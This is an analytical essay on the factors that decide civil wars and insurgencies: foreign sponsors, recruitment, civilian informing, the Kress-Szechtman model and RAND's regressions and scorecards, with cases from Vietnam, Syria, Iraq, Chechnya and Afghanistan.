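The greater danger for a government is coming to depend on its sponsor. The United States halved its funding for South Vietnam between 1973 and 1974. By late 1974 a fifth of the South Vietnamese air force was grounded for lack of fuel and spare parts, and the army was rationing artillery shells. South Vietnam collapsed the next year. The Soviet Union cut its aid to Ethiopia in 1989, and two years later rebels overthrew the government and Eritrea broke away. *Civil War Termination* attributes the Soviet decision to the end of the Cold War, so the rebels benefited from a change they had not caused.

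### Syria, December 2024

Syria is a more recent example. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah supported President Bashar al-Assad, while the United States, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and others supported various opponents. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes a dramatic escalation of foreign intervention in 2015, the year Russia entered the war on Assad's side. Over the next few years, his government recovered most of the large cities.

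On 27 November 2024, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that controlled much of the north-western province of Idlib, launched an offensive with its allies. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, more than 13 years after the war began, and Assad fled to Russia.

Assad's backers could not easily rescue him again. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Hezbollah had just lost its leader and many of its fighters in a war with Israel, which had also bombed Iran. The rebels in Idlib had caused none of this. As in Mozambique and Ethiopia, an outside power's troubles elsewhere changed the balance of a civil war.

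Russia still supported Assad, and its aircraft bombed the rebels as they advanced, but air strikes could not hold cities that Assad's badly paid soldiers were abandoning. The rebels had also become stronger. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had spent years building a government and a more disciplined army in Idlib, partly protected by Turkish troops and a ceasefire between Turkey and Russia. The weakness of Assad's backers helps explain why nobody stopped the offensive, but not why his army collapsed so quickly.

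## Where recruits come from and why civilians inform

Foreign sponsors can send money and rifles, but they rarely send enough fighters or much intelligence, so most rebel movements have to get both from the civilians they live among. Those civilians can also tell the army where the rebels are, so a movement's growth depends on how many join it and how many inform on it.

### Why people join

Grievance is the most familiar explanation for why people risk joining a rebel group. They may be poor, excluded by the state, or hurt by its soldiers. Some recruits join for the immediate reward of pay, food or loot, and others for protection. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) argued in *How Free Is "Free Riding" in Civil Wars?* that staying neutral is often no safer than fighting, since an army that can't tell rebels from civilians may kill either. Friends and relatives bring in some recruits, and armed men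 abduct others.

The best-known attempt to compare these motives comes from Sierra Leone, where the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) fought the government between 1991 and 2002. From June to August 2003, Humphreys and Weinstein (2004) surveyed a representative sample of 1,043 former fighters from the RUF and the Civil Defence Forces, militias that had fought on the government's side. They also surveyed 184 people who had not fought, which made it possible to compare fighters with non-fighters.

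About 88 per cent of the RUF's fighters said that the group had abducted them, while very few militia members said they had been abducted into theirs. The RUF figure may be somewhat high, because a war crimes court had begun work in Freetown and former rebels had good reason to say they had no choice. RUF members also spoke of corruption and of promises of jobs, money and women. Militia members more often said that they were defending their communities, and they had usually joined through friends, relatives or local leaders.

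*Who Fights?* (Humphreys and Weinstein 2008) found statistically that poverty, lack of schooling and political alienation predicted who joined the rebels, but also who joined the militias defending the state. Simple accounts of grievance have trouble explaining this, because resentment of the state should not lead poor people to defend it. Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that these traits may instead mark people who are more open to violence in general, or easier for leaders to manipulate.

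Material rewards and social pressure mattered too. The Monkey Cage (2008), a political science blog, quoted the study's conclusion that "multiple logics of participation do coexist within the same conflict". This is a sensible reading of the data, although a survey of former fighters leaves out those who died, and people may remember their motives differently after a war.

Abduction can fill the ranks of an established army, but it helps a band little in its first weeks. The band has to guard its captives, and any who escape can lead soldiers to the camp. A new group's first members are therefore much more likely to be volunteers the founders already know.

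### Popular rebels and successful rebels

RAND rated the rebels' popularity in the 89 wars it studied as high, medium or low. It also gave separate figures for the 56 wars in which the rebels were not seeking secession or autonomy. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Rebels' popularity | Government won | Mixed | Government lost | Ongoing | Rebel share of decisive cases | Rebel share of concluded cases |
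|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars: high | 12 | 9 (printed as 2) | 15 | 4 | 15 of 27 (56%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| All wars: medium | 5 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| All wars: low | 11 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Without secessionists: high | 2 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Without secessionists: medium | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
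| Without secessionists: low | 11 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The study lists 2 mixed outcomes for highly popular movements, which is almost certainly a misprint for 9. With a 2, the mixed outcomes add up to 12 instead of 19, and the full set of wars has fewer mixed outcomes for highly popular movements than the smaller set without secessionists. A 9 also fits the statement in the accompanying text that popular rebels lost a third of the time.

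Across all the wars, popularity seems to help only moderately. Among decisive cases, a gap as large as the one between the high and low rows would arise by chance about one time in ten. Without the secessionists, the chance is less than one in 100.

Including secessionists makes the pattern less clear because analysts judged popularity in the region the rebels were fighting for. A movement could have nearly everyone's support in a small province and still face a country many times larger. Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives ten losses, five wins and five mixed outcomes for highly popular secessionists.

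The sharper pattern still doesn't show that popularity wins wars. People often warm to a movement once it looks likely to win, and the analysts knew the outcomes when they rated its popularity. The comparison also leaves only 12 decisive cases in the high-popularity group. But unpopular rebels did badly in both sets of figures, so it is hard to argue that civilians' opinions are irrelevant.

### Sympathy and supplies

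A farmer can sympathize with the rebels without helping them replace a lost rifle, so it matters whether support is popular or tangible. *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers*, a RAND study of 30 wars that began and ended between 1978 and 2008, tried to separate the two. It scored 76 factors for each war and for each phase within it.

In most of the wars, popular support and tangible support went together. Rebels whom the population supported could replace their people and supplies, and rebels without that support could not. When the two diverged, RAND found that victory went with tangible support. Paul, Clarke and Grill, in *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008*, call a government's ability to cut off tangible support the single best predictor of its success.

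The finding is useful but nearly true by definition. A movement that can no longer replace its fighters and ammunition is already losing, whether the cause is a closed border, a lost battle or hostile villagers. The finding also rests on few cases, since the two kinds of support diverged in only a minority of the 30 wars. One reader of the summary by Paul and colleagues agreed that sealing Afghanistan's borders and stopping the money would plainly have helped, but complained that the summary left out the difficult part, which was how to do it.

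Popular support probably matters most to rebels who have no sponsor or other source of supplies, because they depend on local people for food, shelter and recruits. Even a well-supplied group needs local people not to tell the army where it is hiding.

### Why civilians talk to the army

Civilians also inform for reasons other than wanting the government to win. *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies* (Kress, 2014) distinguishes people's attitudes from their behaviour. People may help rebels they dislike because the rebels control the village at night, or report rebels they like for money or to keep soldiers away. Their behaviour can therefore change quickly even when their loyalties hardly change.

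Fear is often the main reason civilians don't inform. Kalyvas (2006) argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* that people denounce their neighbours mostly where one side has enough control to protect informers, and that many do it to settle private quarrels. So more control should bring more information, though some of it will be false.

Practical obstacles can also keep civilians from informing. An Afghanistan veteran writing in War on the Rocks recalled that on his first deployment, civilians could pass on information only by walking up to the base's gate in daylight. Few did, presumably because others could see them. His unit paid for development projects, but local leaders didn't support the government in return. On his second deployment, the unit concentrated on gathering information and helped its Afghan partners do the same. It received tips, and its raids captured rebel financiers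 and forgers, though the two deployments may have differed in other ways.

Information can partly replace firepower. *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020) reviews equations, named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, that track how two forces wear each other down. If soldiers are in full view but can only fire blindly into the area where guerrillas are hiding, the army must be twice as effective per soldier as it would need to be against visible opponents to have an even chance. The advantage it needs falls to less than 25 per cent if it can locate half of the guerrillas, but is still more than 65 per cent if it can locate only a tenth of them. The calculation leaves out the civilians whom the blind fire hits.

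### The Kress-Szechtman model

Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, added those civilians. Their model has three equations:

dG/dt = β − αI

dI/dt = −γG × [μ + (1 − μ) × I/P] + θ(C)

C = γG × (1 − μ) × (1 − I/P)

G is the number of soldiers, I is the number of rebels, and P is the large, constant population the rebels hide among. dG/dt and dI/dt are the rates at which the army and the rebel force grow or shrink. Each month, the government adds β soldiers, each rebel puts α soldiers out of action, and each soldier hits γ people.

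The quality of the government's intelligence, μ, runs from 0 to 1. A share μ of the soldiers' fire is well informed and hits rebels. The rest lands on the population at random, so it hits a rebel with probability I/P and a civilian otherwise. C is the number of civilians hit each month, and θ(C) is the number of people who join the rebels as a result.

When the rebels are few, I/P is close to zero, and nearly all the badly informed fire hits civilians. Suppose each civilian hit produces θ recruits on average. The rebels then lose about γGμ people a month and gain about θγG(1 − μ). They grow if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when

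μ < θ / (1 + θ)

The threshold does not depend on the army's size, G, or its firepower, γ. If intelligence is below the threshold, a small movement grows however many soldiers the government sends, and more soldiers make it grow faster.

### Poor and good intelligence compared

Take a district of 100,000 people with 500 rebels and 1,000 soldiers. Each soldier hits 0.1 people a month, so the army hits 100, and every four civilians hit produce one recruit (θ = 0.25). The threshold for μ is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The first month looks like this, to the nearest whole number:

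| Intelligence (μ) | Rebels hit | Civilians hit | New recruits | Change in rebel numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (poor) | 10 | 90 | 22 | +12 |
| 0.2 (threshold) | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 (good) | 50 | 50 | 12 | −38 |

When the government has poor intelligence, the movement gains 12 people in the first month. If the government responds by doubling the army without learning more about the rebels, the movement gains 24.

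This growth eventually slows, because random fire hits more rebels as their share of the population rises. At a μ of 0.1, it stops when about 11 per cent of the population, or 11,100 people, have joined. Whether the government lasts that long depends on its reinforcements. If each rebel puts 0.01 soldiers out of action a month and the government adds 20 soldiers a month, the army starts to shrink once there are more than 2,000 rebels, and the government eventually loses. To hold the rebels at 11,100, it would have to add at least 111 soldiers a month.

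With good intelligence, the 500 rebels are gone in about a year. But Kress notes that even with intelligence above the threshold, the rebels win if they start with enough people to destroy the army first.

Kress and Szechtman also consider what happens if intelligence gets worse as the rebels become fewer and harder to find. Each time the army nearly defeats them, it hits more bystanders, and new recruits rebuild the movement, so the government can only contain the insurgency. Kress describes two kinds of stalemate in the model. In the fragile kind, the government uses little force, and a small change can lead to its collapse. The other kind is more stable but much more violent. INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), a summary from the journal's publisher, says that even with good intelligence, a government may only be able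 to contain an insurgency.

### Where the model is too simple

That conclusion is too strong for very small groups. The Ugandan army destroyed or expelled 12 of the 16 groups that Lewis studied, and Bolivia defeated Guevara's band. Intelligence about a group doesn't necessarily get worse as the group gets smaller, because a new band of strangers may have few friends to hide it, and villagers may report it at once. The equations also assume that the number of rebels shrinks smoothly towards zero, but soldiers can catch a real band of a dozen people in one night.

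The model probably overstates civilian harm as well, because in it every shot that misses a rebel hits a civilian. If only one stray shot in ten harmed anyone, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.2 to about 0.024, and even a badly informed army would usually win. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often soldiers hit bystanders and how many of the victims' friends and relatives join the rebels, and hardly any government knows these numbers.

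In other respects, the model's assumptions favor the government. Rebels in the model gain recruits only when the army harms civilians, so the rebellion would not grow if the government held its fire. This may explain the paper's subtitle, "A Best-Case Scenario". Real rebels also recruit through pay, friendship and abduction.

Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, relax some of these assumptions. They add a constant for recruits who join because of existing grievances, even if the army harms nobody. They also let recruitment rise with civilian harm at first and then level off or fall, for instance because frightened people turn against the rebels or the army has cut the rebels off from the population. In some versions of the model, the two sides can reach several different balances, and an increase in firepower can cause the government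 to lose.

The paper also assumes that the army harms civilians mainly where civilians and rebels are mixed together. The army then does little harm when there are very few rebels, so the cycle of bad intelligence and new recruits is much weaker at the start. This assumption seems plausible for a band in the forest but less so for a few gunmen in a town. The paper fits none of its curves to data, so it shows what could happen but not which version is right.

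### Civilian harm in Iraq, Vietnam and Chechnya

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested the link between civilian harm and rebel strength in 104 Iraqi districts, week by week from 2004 to 2009. They used military records of insurgent attacks and a count of civilian deaths based largely on press reports. After American and allied forces killed civilians in a district, insurgent attacks there increased. After insurgents killed civilians, attacks decreased. But in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, killings by insurgents had no such effect.

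A change within a week or so is too fast for much recruitment. Condra and Shapiro think civilians gave or withheld information to punish whichever side had done the harm. Shaver and Shapiro later tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021), using declassified records of tips. Tips fell after the foreign forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did.

In the Kress-Szechtman equations, civilian harm would then lower the government's intelligence, μ, as well as produce recruits. In the example above, if the government's own mistakes lowered μ from 0.25 to 0.15, a monthly loss of seven rebels would become a gain of six.

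Afghanistan provides better evidence of a slower reaction. Condra, Felter and colleagues estimated in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010) that a typical incident in which international forces killed civilians led to six extra violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They attribute the increase to revenge, which fits the idea that harming civilians creates fighters.

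These studies share a weakness, which is that soldiers kill more civilians where the fighting is already getting worse, and statistical controls may not fully correct for this. Dell and Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, avoided the problem by using a quirk in how the United States graded the security of hamlets in Vietnam. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded the score to one of five grades. Officers planning air strikes saw only the grade. Two hamlets with almost the same score could therefore be rounded to different grades, and the one with the worse grade was more likely to be bombed.

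Bombing made the insurgents stronger and weakened local government. An average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised the probability that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points and the probability of an insurgent attack by nine points. Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side, and the Marines on the other put more effort into providing security and services. The Army's approach seems to have led to more attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans, though this comparison is less convincing because the two forces may have differed in other ways.

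Lyall (2009) found the opposite in Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, he studied Russian artillery fire between 2000 and 2005. Russian gunners often shelled villages at irregular intervals to harass the rebels, with little regard for what the people there had done. Lyall matched roughly 160 cases of shelling with similar villages that the Russians had not shelled, and compared insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after the shelling. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 per cent relative to the others. Deadlier shelling did not provoke more retaliation.

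Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Ninety days is long enough for shelling to disrupt a rebel unit's supplies, but perhaps too short for an angry teenager to become a fighter. In Vietnam, Dell and Querubin counted guerrilla squads and political activity as well as attacks. A village could produce fewer attacks for three months and more recruits afterwards.

The rebels' organisation probably mattered too. The Vietnamese communists had a party network that could recruit angry villagers, and North Vietnam supplied them with weapons. In Chechnya the rebels were losing ground after 2000, and people who hated the Russians may have seen little point in joining. Villagers may also have blamed the rebels for drawing fire and pressed them to leave. The Vietnam and Chechnya studies each cover only one war, so neither can establish which of these differences was decisive.

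The Vietnamese result is the strongest evidence of cause, because the rounding rule had nothing to do with how hamlets would react to bombs. Lyall's study is also careful, and it shows that harming civilians does not always produce more attacks. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki note that Aqil Shah, in work on American drone strikes in Pakistan, questions attributing recruitment to civilian deaths without direct evidence of a connection.

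Repression has a poor record over whole wars. Only two of the eight government wins in the 30-war study, in Turkey and Croatia, involved escalating repression and collective punishment in the decisive phase. RAND found that repression could win an intermediate phase, but that most governments that gained the upper hand this way later lost, as in Somalia, Burundi, Tajikistan and Kosovo. Lyall's 24 per cent could be one such temporary gain. But governments in serious trouble may be more likely to use repression, which would make it look less effective than it is. The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton argued in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) that several governments had won by using force against rebels and civilians while making deals with rival elites.

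### Terror by rebels

Rebels also suffer when they harm civilians. RAND found that rebels who used indiscriminate terror tended to lose. Rebels can become less popular than their cause, often because of their tactics and how they treat civilians. The outcome was somewhat more closely related to the rebels' own popularity than to that of their cause. However, the 24 wars in which the two differed ended in much the same way as the rest, so a loss of popularity did not always lead to defeat.

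In Peru, the Shining Path killed 69 people in and around the town of Lucanamarca in April 1983, many of them with axes and machetes, after villagers had turned against it. Peasants in the region increasingly organised patrols to keep the guerrillas out. The army had also killed many villagers, but it later armed the patrols and used what they knew. The villagers were not responsible for the whole defeat, since police captured the movement's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in Lima in September 1992 largely through detective work.

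Rebels may also turn to terror because they are already losing. As they lose informers, they can no longer tell who is betraying them, so they punish whole villages, much as a badly informed army does. The loss of local support could then cause both the terror and the defeat.

Targeted intimidation can work much better. Kress describes a model in which rebels who control an area divide their resources between benefits for the population and violence against suspected government supporters. A small shift in that balance can sharply change how many people actively help the government. The threat has to be selective, because people gain nothing by keeping quiet if the rebels may kill them anyway.

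Civilians don't judge both sides by the same standard. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in the Pashtun heartland of the Taliban. Direct questions would have been dangerous, so they described policy proposals and varied whether the Taliban or the international forces had endorsed them. Men who reported harm by the international forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the international forces. Most of the Taliban were Pashtuns, so villagers may have been readier to excuse them than to excuse outsiders.

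## How the factors combine and how well they predict outcomes

The tables for havens, sponsors and popularity all count the same 89 wars, so one rebel victory can appear in each as evidence for a different cause. In an appendix to *How Insurgencies End*, RAND tried to separate the causes with a regression, a method that estimates how much each factor matters while the others stay the same.

### RAND's regression

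The analysts scored each of the 73 concluded wars 3 if the government won, 2 if the outcome was mixed and 0 if the rebels won. The regression then gives each factor a weight, called a coefficient, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Positive coefficients mean a factor is associated with government success, and negative ones with rebel success. The table omits the coefficients for democracies and autocracies, which were close to zero, and its last column ignores minus signs.

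| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error | Coefficient divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State support for rebels | −0.59 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Rebels' use of terror | 0.30 | 0.13 | 2.2 |
| Haven for rebels | −0.26 | 0.13 | 1.98 |
| Rebels sought independence or majority rule | −1.07 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Government popularity | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Government part democratic, part autocratic | −0.86 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
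| Government strength | 0.22 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| Rebels sought secession | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Urbanisation and income | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Rebels' organisation | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value by chance. With this many wars, a coefficient has to be about 2.00 times its standard error to be significant at the 95 per cent level. A factor with no effect would reach that threshold only one time in 20. State support and terror were significant, and havens fell just short.

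The result for terror is less certain than the one for state support, because if none of the 12 factors had any effect, there would still be a nearly even chance that at least one of them passed.

RAND scored state support as 2 if it continued, 1 if there was none and 0 if the sponsor withdrew. The predicted outcome is therefore 1.18 lower when a sponsor stays than when it withdraws, which is more than a third of the whole scale. But this scoring gives the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 the same effect, and the counts behind the sponsorship table don't support that. The raw average outcome was 2.24 both when the sponsor withdrew and when the rebels had no state sponsor, but 0.70 when the sponsor stayed.

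The regression has an R-squared of 0.61, which means it accounts for 61 per cent of the variation in the outcome numbers, not that it predicts 61 per cent of wars correctly. R-squared rises whenever an analyst adds another factor, even a useless one, and correcting for this lowers it to 0.53. Even that is probably too high, because RAND kept the factors that gave the best results and dropped those that explained little. RAND calls its findings "interesting and suggestive rather than definitive".

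RAND says that few factors were significant mainly because the factors are correlated with one another. Measuring the effect of a haven alone requires many wars in which rebels had a haven but no sponsor, or a sponsor but no haven. This regression has about six wars for each factor. The 95 per cent range runs from −0.51 to almost exactly zero for the haven coefficient, and from −0.89 to −0.29 for state support. The ranges overlap, so the regression can't show that havens are unimportant, or even that they matter less than sponsors.

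### The forecast for 16 unfinished wars

Each war's score is the sum of its weighted factors, and a high score is a good sign for the government. RAND divided the scores into three bands and sorted the 16 ongoing wars into them.

| Score | Government won | Mixed | Rebels won | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2.20 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 1.18 to 2.20 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Under 1.18 | 0 | 3 | 21 | 0 |

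It concluded that governments would probably win 14 of the 16 ongoing wars and that the other two would have mixed outcomes. Its table didn't justify that much confidence, since governments had won only 22 of the 28 concluded wars in the top band. If the ongoing wars followed the past rates in each band, governments would win about 12, about four would have mixed outcomes, and rebels would have an even chance of winning one.

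RAND did not name the two wars it expected to end in compromise, so we can check only the totals. In the table below, we judge each war by events up to the end of 2025.

| War | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia (FARC) | The FARC made peace in 2016 and became a party, though splinter groups fight on | Mixed |
| Philippines (New People's Army) | The rebels are much weaker but have not stopped fighting | Unresolved |
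| North-east India | Some groups have signed agreements, others have not | Unresolved |
| Sri Lanka | The army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 | Government won |
| India (Maoists) | Security forces killed the Maoists' leader in May 2025 and many fighters surrendered | Unresolved |
| Uganda (Lord's Resistance Army) | The group left Uganda by 2006 and survives as small bands abroad | Government won |
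| Kashmir | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in April 2025 | Unresolved |
| Somalia | The jihadist group al-Shabaab still holds much of the countryside | Unresolved |
| Niger Delta | An amnesty in 2009 paid militants to disarm | Mixed |
| Chechnya | Russia declared its operation over in 2009 | Government won |
| Israel and the Palestinians | The uprising of 2000 faded by 2005, but a far larger war began in Gaza in 2023 | Unresolved |
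| Afghanistan | The Taliban took Kabul in 2021 | Rebels won |
| Ivory Coast | The rebels' leader became prime minister in 2007, and former rebels helped remove the president in 2011 | Mixed |
| Darfur | Several rebel groups joined the government after a deal in 2020, but a new war began in 2023 | Mixed |
| Iraq | The government retook the last towns held by Islamic State in 2017 | Government won |
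| Southern Thailand | Years of talks have produced no settlement | Unresolved |

Nine of the wars had ended, with four government wins, four mixed outcomes and one rebel victory. Governments could therefore win at most 11 of the 16, even by winning all seven that continued, so the forecast of 14 has failed. Ivory Coast could instead count as a second rebel victory, and the Niger Delta and Darfur as government wins. But the forecast would still be wrong, because governments didn't win in Afghanistan, Colombia or Ivory Coast, and it allowed for only two such wars.

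The more cautious forecast, based on the past rates in each band, could still prove right. If governments won all seven unresolved wars, the totals would be 11 government wins, four mixed outcomes and one rebel victory, very close to the forecast. India may well defeat the Maoists, but governments are unlikely to win all seven wars.

The scores did better at predicting that few rebels would win. At the average rate for the 73 concluded wars, rebels would have won about three of the nine, but they won only one. Chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in nine, so this only mildly supports the regression.

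The one rebel victory was in Afghanistan, where the government depended on foreign military help. RAND had left such help out of its regression because only 21 of the wars involved it, so the regression was poorly suited to predict the victory.

### The scorecard in *Paths to Victory*

RAND's *Paths to Victory* counted what governments did well and badly, but didn't estimate a separate weight for each factor. It covers 71 wars fought between 1944 and 2010, but its statistics leave out one unclear case and eleven wars that it attributed to the end of colonialism or apartheid. The eleven include Kenya, which the earlier study had recorded as a government win, so the exclusions did not remove only rebel victories. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59 wars and lost 31.

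The scorecard lists 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. The good ones include providing basic services, avoiding excessive force and having adequate intelligence. The bad ones include collective punishment combined with escalating repression, reliance on looting, and failure to adapt when the rebels change their methods. A government's score is the number of good practices minus the number of bad ones in the decisive phase of the war. Every government that lost scored between −11 and −1, and every one that won scored between 2 and 15.

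RAND also looked for practices that all the winners shared. It used qualitative comparative analysis, a method developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin, which Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, had applied to the first 30 wars. The method records each condition as present or absent and searches for combinations that always accompany a particular outcome. It found three practices that were present in every government win and never all present in a loss:

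- The government substantially reduced the rebels' tangible support. All 28 winners did this, and only two losers did.
- The government and its forces were committed to winning, and were not mainly trying to get rich, keep foreign aid flowing or avoid combat. Commitment was lacking in 17 wars, and the rebels won them all.
- The government's forces adapted when the rebels changed their strategy or tactics.

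The larger set of wars also supports the earlier finding that supplies matter more than sympathy. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut the rebels' tangible support but not their popular support. In three other wars, most people backed the government but the rebels' supplies kept coming, and the government lost all three.

RAND observes that good practices "run in packs". A government that can cut off the rebels' supplies can usually also run a water system and coordinate its forces. Because the practices occur together, the scorecard can identify competent governments, but it can't show which practice a government should try first. The regression had the same problem with havens and sponsors.

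### Prediction after the fact

The scorecard matches the outcomes of all 59 wars, but this is weaker evidence than correct predictions would be, because the outcomes were already known. Hindsight can also affect the ratings. A losing army may have changed its tactics many times, but a rater who knows it lost may judge those changes insufficient.

The scores also cover only the decisive phase. RAND acknowledges that some winners failed to adapt in earlier phases and lost them. A general in the middle of a war doesn't know whether the current phase will be decisive.

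RAND also changed the list of practices as it added wars. Its earlier scorecard, for the first 30 wars, had 15 good practices and 12 bad ones, and it also separated wins from losses perfectly. The later version dropped nine of those 27 items, including half of the bad ones, and added eight new ones. Being an external occupier and resettling civilians no longer counted against the government's side, but corrupt personal rule now did. The additional wars could have been an independent test of the first list, but the researchers revised the list while adding them, so the second perfect score is much weaker evidence than it looks.

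The researchers reasonably defend the finding on commitment by arguing that "commitment" means more than having good soldiers. In several wars, a foreign power sent professional, well-motivated troops, but the local government and its army did not show the same resolve, and the rebels won all of these wars. The researchers also stress that the pattern holds in all 59 wars without special explanations for any of them.

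RAND made only modest claims about the future. It called the first scorecard a "useful prognostication tool", but said that adding more wars would probably change the model slightly. On this view, a score shows whether a government is on a path that has usually led to victory. That is a sensible use, but nobody can say how reliable the score is until someone has scored many wars before they end.

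### Afghanistan as a test

RAND scored one war before its outcome was known. In early 2011, it asked 11 experts to rate the campaign in Afghanistan on the first scorecard. A good practice counted only if it was present in most of the contested area, while a bad one counted if it was more than an isolated incident. Items the experts disagreed on received half a point. The campaign scored +3.5, between the highest score for a loss in the first 30 wars (0) and the lowest for a win (+5).

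The score looked more encouraging on the revised scorecard. *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) found eight good practices and six bad ones in early 2013, a balance of +2. *COIN Scorecard Update* (Paul and Clarke, 2016) reported the same balance for 2015. No government in the 59 wars had lost with a score that high.

Both panels also reported serious problems with two of the three practices that all past winners had shared. The Afghan side had failed to disrupt the flow of support to the Taliban, and its forces had not shown enough commitment. These failures pointed to the defeat that came in 2021, even though the total score had pointed to a government win.

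This suggests the short list is more useful than the long one, though the evidence is from only one war. The total score may also have been fair when the experts gave it. The 2013 panel worried that the Afghan government would not be able to keep up several good practices once foreign troops left. Paul and Clarke thought a negotiated settlement was the most promising outcome, and they treated the score as one input to planning rather than as a forecast.

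### Hierarchies and networks

The scorecard mostly measures what governments do, but rebels can also choose how to organise themselves. A hierarchical movement has a clear chain of command, like an army, while a networked one consists of loosely connected cells or bands. RAND classified the 89 wars by the structure of the main rebel group, and the percentages below come from its counts.

| Rebels' structure | Government won | Mixed | Government lost | Ongoing | Rebel share of decisive cases | Rebel share of concluded cases |
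|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 18 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 20 of 38 (53%) | 20 of 49 (41%) |
| Part hierarchy, part network | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Networked | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |

The table has one fewer rebel victory than the study's total of 26. RAND says that networked rebels lost "significantly more often" than they won, but seven losses and three wins are too few to establish this. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in three. Chance would also produce a gap like the one between networks and hierarchies in decisive cases more than a quarter of the time.

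The categories are also rough. RAND admits that an analyst could argue almost equally well for either label in many of the wars. Chechen rebels, for example, had both a central command and village militias that fought only near home.

If networked movements really do lose more often, the reason may be that loosely connected cells are bad at fighting wars, or that weak movements are unable to impose a hierarchy. RAND leaves the question open. Under Maoist doctrine, rebels are supposed to progress from loose bands to a regular army as they gain strength, so hierarchy can result from success. Some networked movements also needed at least a short period of central command before they won.

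In southern Thailand, the change went in the other direction. Two Malay Muslim groups, each with its own chain of command, fought the Thai state from the 1960s. They were already faltering when they became a network in the mid-1980s by joining a splinter group in a loose coalition. Thailand persuaded Malaysia to deny them a haven, and within a few years all three groups no longer mattered. The insurgency restarted around 2001 as a collection of independent cells.

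Hierarchies have their own weakness, because the government can remove the person at the top. By RAND's count, governments won eight of the 11 concluded wars in which they killed or captured a dominant military leader, but only six of the 28 in which such a leader survived and stayed free. Leaders are easier to catch when the government is already winning, so removing them may be partly a sign of success. Movements run by councils can often replace the people they lose, as Hamas and South Africa's African National Congress did.

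### The Tupamaros

The Tupamaros of Uruguay are RAND's clearest example of a network, and they chose that structure deliberately. An executive committee coordinated columns of 30 to 50 people, each divided into cells of five to ten. Every column gathered its own intelligence, kept its own supplies and could act alone, so in theory one surviving column could rebuild the whole movement. Committees of sympathisers outside the underground found recruits, supplies and people with useful skills.

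For several years the police could not stop the Tupamaros, who robbed banks and kidnapped officials and diplomats. In September 1971 more than 100 of them tunnelled out of a prison in Montevideo, and the government then put the army in charge of fighting them. In April 1972, after the Tupamaros had killed several people connected with the security forces, parliament declared a state of internal war. By the end of the year the army had defeated the group and imprisoned most of its leaders.

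A simple calculation shows how a network of cells can survive for years and then collapse in months. Suppose that each arrest leads to an average of r further arrests, because prisoners talk or soldiers find papers. Each initial arrest then removes an average of 1/(1 − r) members in total, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the arrests can continue until few members are left. Cells keep r low by limiting what each member knows, but shared hideouts and supply committees link the cells. The Uruguayan army also tortured prisoners, which probably raised r.

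The Tupamaros were a network at the height of their strength, rather than a beaten army that had broken up into cells, and they still lost. Weakness therefore can't be the whole reason networks do badly. But a conventional chain of command would hardly have helped the Tupamaros in a capital city full of police.

Urbanisation may explain much of the pattern. RAND found that urban rebels tend to form networks and rural ones hierarchies. Governments won eight wars and lost 19 in countries where less than 40 per cent of people lived in towns, but won 20 and lost seven in more urban countries. Uruguay was one of the most urban countries in the world. Networks may therefore lose mainly because rebels tend to form them where any rebellion is likely to fail. The regression is consistent with this explanation, since after allowing for urbanisation and the other factors, the estimated effect of organisation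 was smaller than its standard error.

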